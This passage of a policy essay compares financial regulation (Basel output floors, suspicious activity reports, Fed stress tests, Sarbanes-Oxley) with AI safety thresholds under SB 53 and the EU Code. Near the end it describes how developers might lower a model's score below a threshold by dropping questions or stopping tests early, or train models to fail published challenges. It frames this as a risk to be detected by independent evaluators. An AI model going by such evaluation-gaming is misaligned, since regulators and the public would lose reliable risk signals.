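In the Basel Committee's example, which Arnal and Lannoo reproduce, a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of 76 using its own models and 140 using the standard weights. The bank must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, which is 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, this floor raises the capital it must hold from 6.1 to 8.1. If the bank could not use models, it would have to hold 11.2.

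The floor works even if the supervisor never finds out which estimate is wrong. It also preserves some reward for careful modelling, because a bank with safe loans can still reduce its capital requirement by up to 27.5%. But standard weights are crude. Under the 1988 accord, critics complained that banks had an incentive to make the riskiest loans in each category, since those paid more but needed no more capital.

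By December 2026, the three main jurisdictions had taken different approaches:

| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| European Union | The floor is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary exceptions until at least 2032 |
| United Kingdom | Final rules start on 1 January 2027, and the transition should end on 1 January 2030 |
| United States | Regulators have proposed removing most internal models for loans, which would make a general floor largely unnecessary |

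The British dates come from Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was still preparing to complete the American rules.

American negotiators insisted on the floor in 2017, according to Risk.net's *Europe's next chore*. The American proposal now gives European banks an argument for weakening the European floor, and the European Commission asked in a 2026 consultation whether it should change the 72.5% figure. Arnal and Lannoo oppose a cut, pointing out that the United States is removing most of the banks' models along with the floor.

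An AI regulator could copy the idea by running a standard test on every model. Suppose it had 100 hacking challenges and decided that any model solving 60 of them must be at least Tier 2, whatever the developer's own experts concluded. A developer could still argue that its model was less dangerous than the score suggested, but it could not place the model below Tier 2. The floor would be only as reliable as the test, and the regulator would have to replace the challenges often because new models might soon solve nearly all of them.

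### When penalties produce too many reports

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they think a customer may be laundering money. The word "suspicious" is deliberately vague. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, and criminals avoid these reports by splitting their money into smaller deposits.

Takáts (2006) argues in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that heavy penalties can make suspicious activity reports less useful. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. The bank is never certain which transactions are criminal, and the government learns little from each report beyond the fact that the bank filed it.

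In a simple version of his model, a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering, and its monitoring system correctly classifies 90% of both the laundering and the legitimate transfers.

| | System raises an alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 990 | 8,910 |
| Share that is money laundering | 8.3% | 0.11% |

Filing a report costs the bank $100, and the authorities eventually discover every case it missed. The bank will report a transfer if the expected fine for staying silent is more than $100:

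- **With a fine of $10,000,** the expected fine is $833 for a transfer that raised an alarm and $11 for one that did not. The bank reports only the 1,080 transfers with alarms, and about one in twelve is money laundering.
- **With a fine of $1 million,** the expected fine for a transfer without an alarm rises to $1,121. The bank reports all 10,000 transfers, and one in a hundred is money laundering.

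With the larger fine, the bank reports every transfer, so the police learn nothing beyond what they already knew, that about one transfer in a hundred is criminal. Takáts suggests lower fines, combined if necessary with a fee for each report. In this example, even with the $1 million fine, a fee of $2,000 would stop the bank from reporting transfers that raised no alarm, and the bank would still report those that did.

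Takáts found that American fines and reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits his argument, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in the government's priorities.

The number of suspicious activity reports has continued to grow, from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects them. FinCEN also received 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in 2025.

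FinCEN's figures suggest that investigators use the reports. In 2025, 11.7% of new criminal investigations by the US tax authority began with a report filed under these rules, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. FinCEN also notes that in 88.6% of the tax authority's new cases, a main suspect appeared in at least one report. This is weaker evidence of use, because with so many reports, a suspect may appear in one that played no part in the case.

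These figures do not show whether investigators would do better with fewer reports, because FinCEN does not give the share of reports that nobody used. There is also evidence that stricter enforcement does not simply produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that they filed more reports afterward, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only the failure to report.

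Fear of liability can therefore make a company publish too much or too little, depending on which mistake the law punishes. Banks face fines for failing to report, so they file more reports, whereas SB 53 gives AI developers a reason to promise less. But an AI developer could also report too much, as banks do, if it called every new model "High" to avoid missing a dangerous one. The public could then no longer tell from the label which models to worry about.

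### Checking the procedure instead of the risk

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, has a broader explanation for defensive documents. In his lecture *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguished two kinds of risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation if they are. Power argued that professionals were spending more and more effort on protecting themselves.

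He thought this was rational for each person but harmful overall. For example, a teacher may get a complaint for writing "she often misses deadlines" in a university reference, but not for writing "she completed the course". As references became blander, employers stopped trusting them and paid consultants to investigate applicants.

Power's argument is similar to the concern about compliance crosswalks. He said that the regulations organisations face are "all individually reasonable", but that each requires a system for showing compliance. He argued that together the regulations drive honest opinions out of formal documents or hide them behind disclaimers. He predicted that auditors' reports would settle into "defensive, uninformative wording", a description that would also fit xAI's June 2026 policy.

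Power's lecture warned of a problem but did not measure it by comparing organisations that faced one regulation with similar organisations that faced several. He also doubted that liability law was the main cause, and expected changing it to make only a small difference because defensive habits had become part of how professionals worked. If he is right, reducing the penalties in SB 53 would not make safety policies much more specific.

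Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, used the financial crisis to argue that companies' risk management had followed the "logic of the audit trail" and failed to deal with the connections between institutions. In Risk&Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management*, he later explained that regulators and banks had carefully documented whether each bank was sound by itself but paid much less attention to what would happen if banks stopped lending to one another.

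According to the same article, checklists for pilots and surgeons save lives because the people using them are about to fly a plane or perform an operation. A risk register that an organisation keeps mainly for investigators is less closely tied to a decision, and people may start to write it with the investigators in mind.

AI developers could apply the same test to their thresholds. A threshold serves as a check on a release if the people making the decision have the threshold and the model's score in front of them. A compliance document that a legal team fills in after the decision is mainly a record for the regulator.

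### Tests run by the supervisor

The Federal Reserve's stress test gives banks much less control. Every year the Fed designs a hypothetical severe recession and uses its own models to calculate how much each large bank would lose. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and share prices fell by 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Under the test's scenario, the 32 banks would have lost nearly $708 billion. Their highest-quality capital would have fallen from 12.8% of risk-weighted assets to 11.2%, compared with a required minimum of 4.5%, and every bank would have stayed above its minimums. This could mean that the banks are strong or that the test is too easy.

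A bank cannot improve its stress test result by writing a vaguer policy or choosing an optimistic model, but it can try to change the test. Industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed in December 2024 to get more information about the test and more say in it, according to Bao (鲍) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

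The Fed has since given them much of what they wanted. In September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed expects this to make capital requirements about half as volatile without much affecting their overall level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, said they would significantly weaken the test. Bao also quotes a former Fed official who considers the test increasingly hollow.

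A good argument for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes only in models they can see. A Federal Reserve (2025) staff memo proposed publishing the models' equations, variables and coefficients. But a bank that knows the scenario in advance can prepare for it and remain exposed to others. According to Findknowdo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Governor Lisa Cook acknowledged this risk but thought that freezing the banks' capital buffers until 2027 reduced it for the 2026 test.

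AI regulators would face the same trade-off. If a regulator published its hacking challenges, a developer could train a model to refuse or fail those. If the regulator kept everything secret, nobody else could tell whether the test was any good. The regulator could publish the pass mark, the types of challenge and some old examples, while keeping the current questions private.

### Better accounts at a higher cost

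The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, provides evidence against Power's pessimism. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as rules about who can approve a payment. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Power feared that this kind of procedural check would become defensive.

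Peter Iliev's 2010 article *The Effect of SOX Section 404* compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares. The two groups were otherwise similar, but those above the line had to comply first. The companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that managers had less room to exaggerate profits. They also paid much higher audit fees, and Iliev concluded that the rule reduced the market value of small companies overall.

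Another study, by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife, Daniel Collins and colleagues in 2008, found that companies that had disclosed weaknesses in their controls had less reliable estimates in their accounts than other companies. The estimates became more reliable when auditors confirmed that the company had fixed the problem.

These findings show that checks on procedure can improve the result the procedure is meant to protect. Mistakes are easier to discover in accounting than in AI safety, though, because many accounting estimates can later be compared with actual results. If a company records $10 million in expected payments and customers pay only $6 million, the error appears in next year's accounts. An auditor who finds that an AI developer followed its testing procedure may never learn whether the tests would have detected a dangerous ability.

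Illinois's audits, which also cover internal controls, could make test records more accurate even if nobody can check the final judgment about catastrophic risk.

### Who sets the threshold, who measures and what failure costs

The table compares the main financial cases with current AI rules. The last column covers the consequences of a bad result and the penalty for breaking the rule.

| Case | Who sets the threshold | Who measures | What failure costs |
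|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' internal models | Regulators set the formula and the minimum | The bank, using approved models | More capital if the estimate is high |
| Output floor | Regulators | The bank, using standard weights | More capital if the models fall below the floor |
| Suspicious activity reports | The bank judges what is suspicious | The bank | A fine for a missed report, but none for a needless one |
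| Stress tests | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve | A larger required capital buffer |
| Internal-control reports | Accounting rules | Managers, then an auditor at larger companies | A public admission of weakness |
| SB 53 | The AI developer | The AI developer | The consequence in its own policy, and up to $1 million for each violation |
| EU Code | The AI developer, which must make its tiers measurable and justify its criteria | The AI developer, often with outside evaluators | Restrictions if the risk is unacceptable, and fines of up to 3% of turnover under the AI Act |

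German banks could not change the formula or the minimum, but their control over one measurement was enough to reduce the capital they needed. Under SB 53, an AI developer also sets the threshold and decides what happens when it is crossed, so it can rewrite the rule instead of biasing a test. The evidence of weakening so far concerns the wording of policies, perhaps partly because outsiders can read the policies but not watch the tests.

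The EU Code makes the wording harder to weaken, at least if the AI Office insists on measurable tiers. Developers would then have more reason to influence the measurements, especially near a threshold. A bank that slightly lowers its risk estimate can hold slightly less capital, but a small change in an AI developer's test score may determine whether it can release a model on time. If a score of 50% triggers a three-month delay, lowering a model's score from 52% to 48% might avoid it. The developer could try to do this by excluding a few questions or stopping a test early, and may have many defensible reasons for either.

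The Code's safety margin does not remove this incentive. If the developer treats 45% as the limit instead of 50%, the incentive then applies to models that score about 46%. The margin does make a small error less dangerous.

Researchers could look for such a bias as Behn and colleagues did, by comparing estimates that had consequences with estimates that did not. Independent evaluators could test the same models as the developers. If the developers' scores were lower than the evaluators' only for models near a threshold that had consequences for the developer, the pattern would resemble the one in Germany. If the scores differed by the same amount for every model, a difference in testing methods would be a better explanation.

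The German study covered tens of thousands of loans a year, whereas leading AI developers each release only a few major models. Supervisors would therefore have to wait years for convincing statistics, or run the most important tests themselves. Banking regulators took ten years to move from internal models in 2007 to the agreement on the output floor, which will not apply in full in Europe until 2030.
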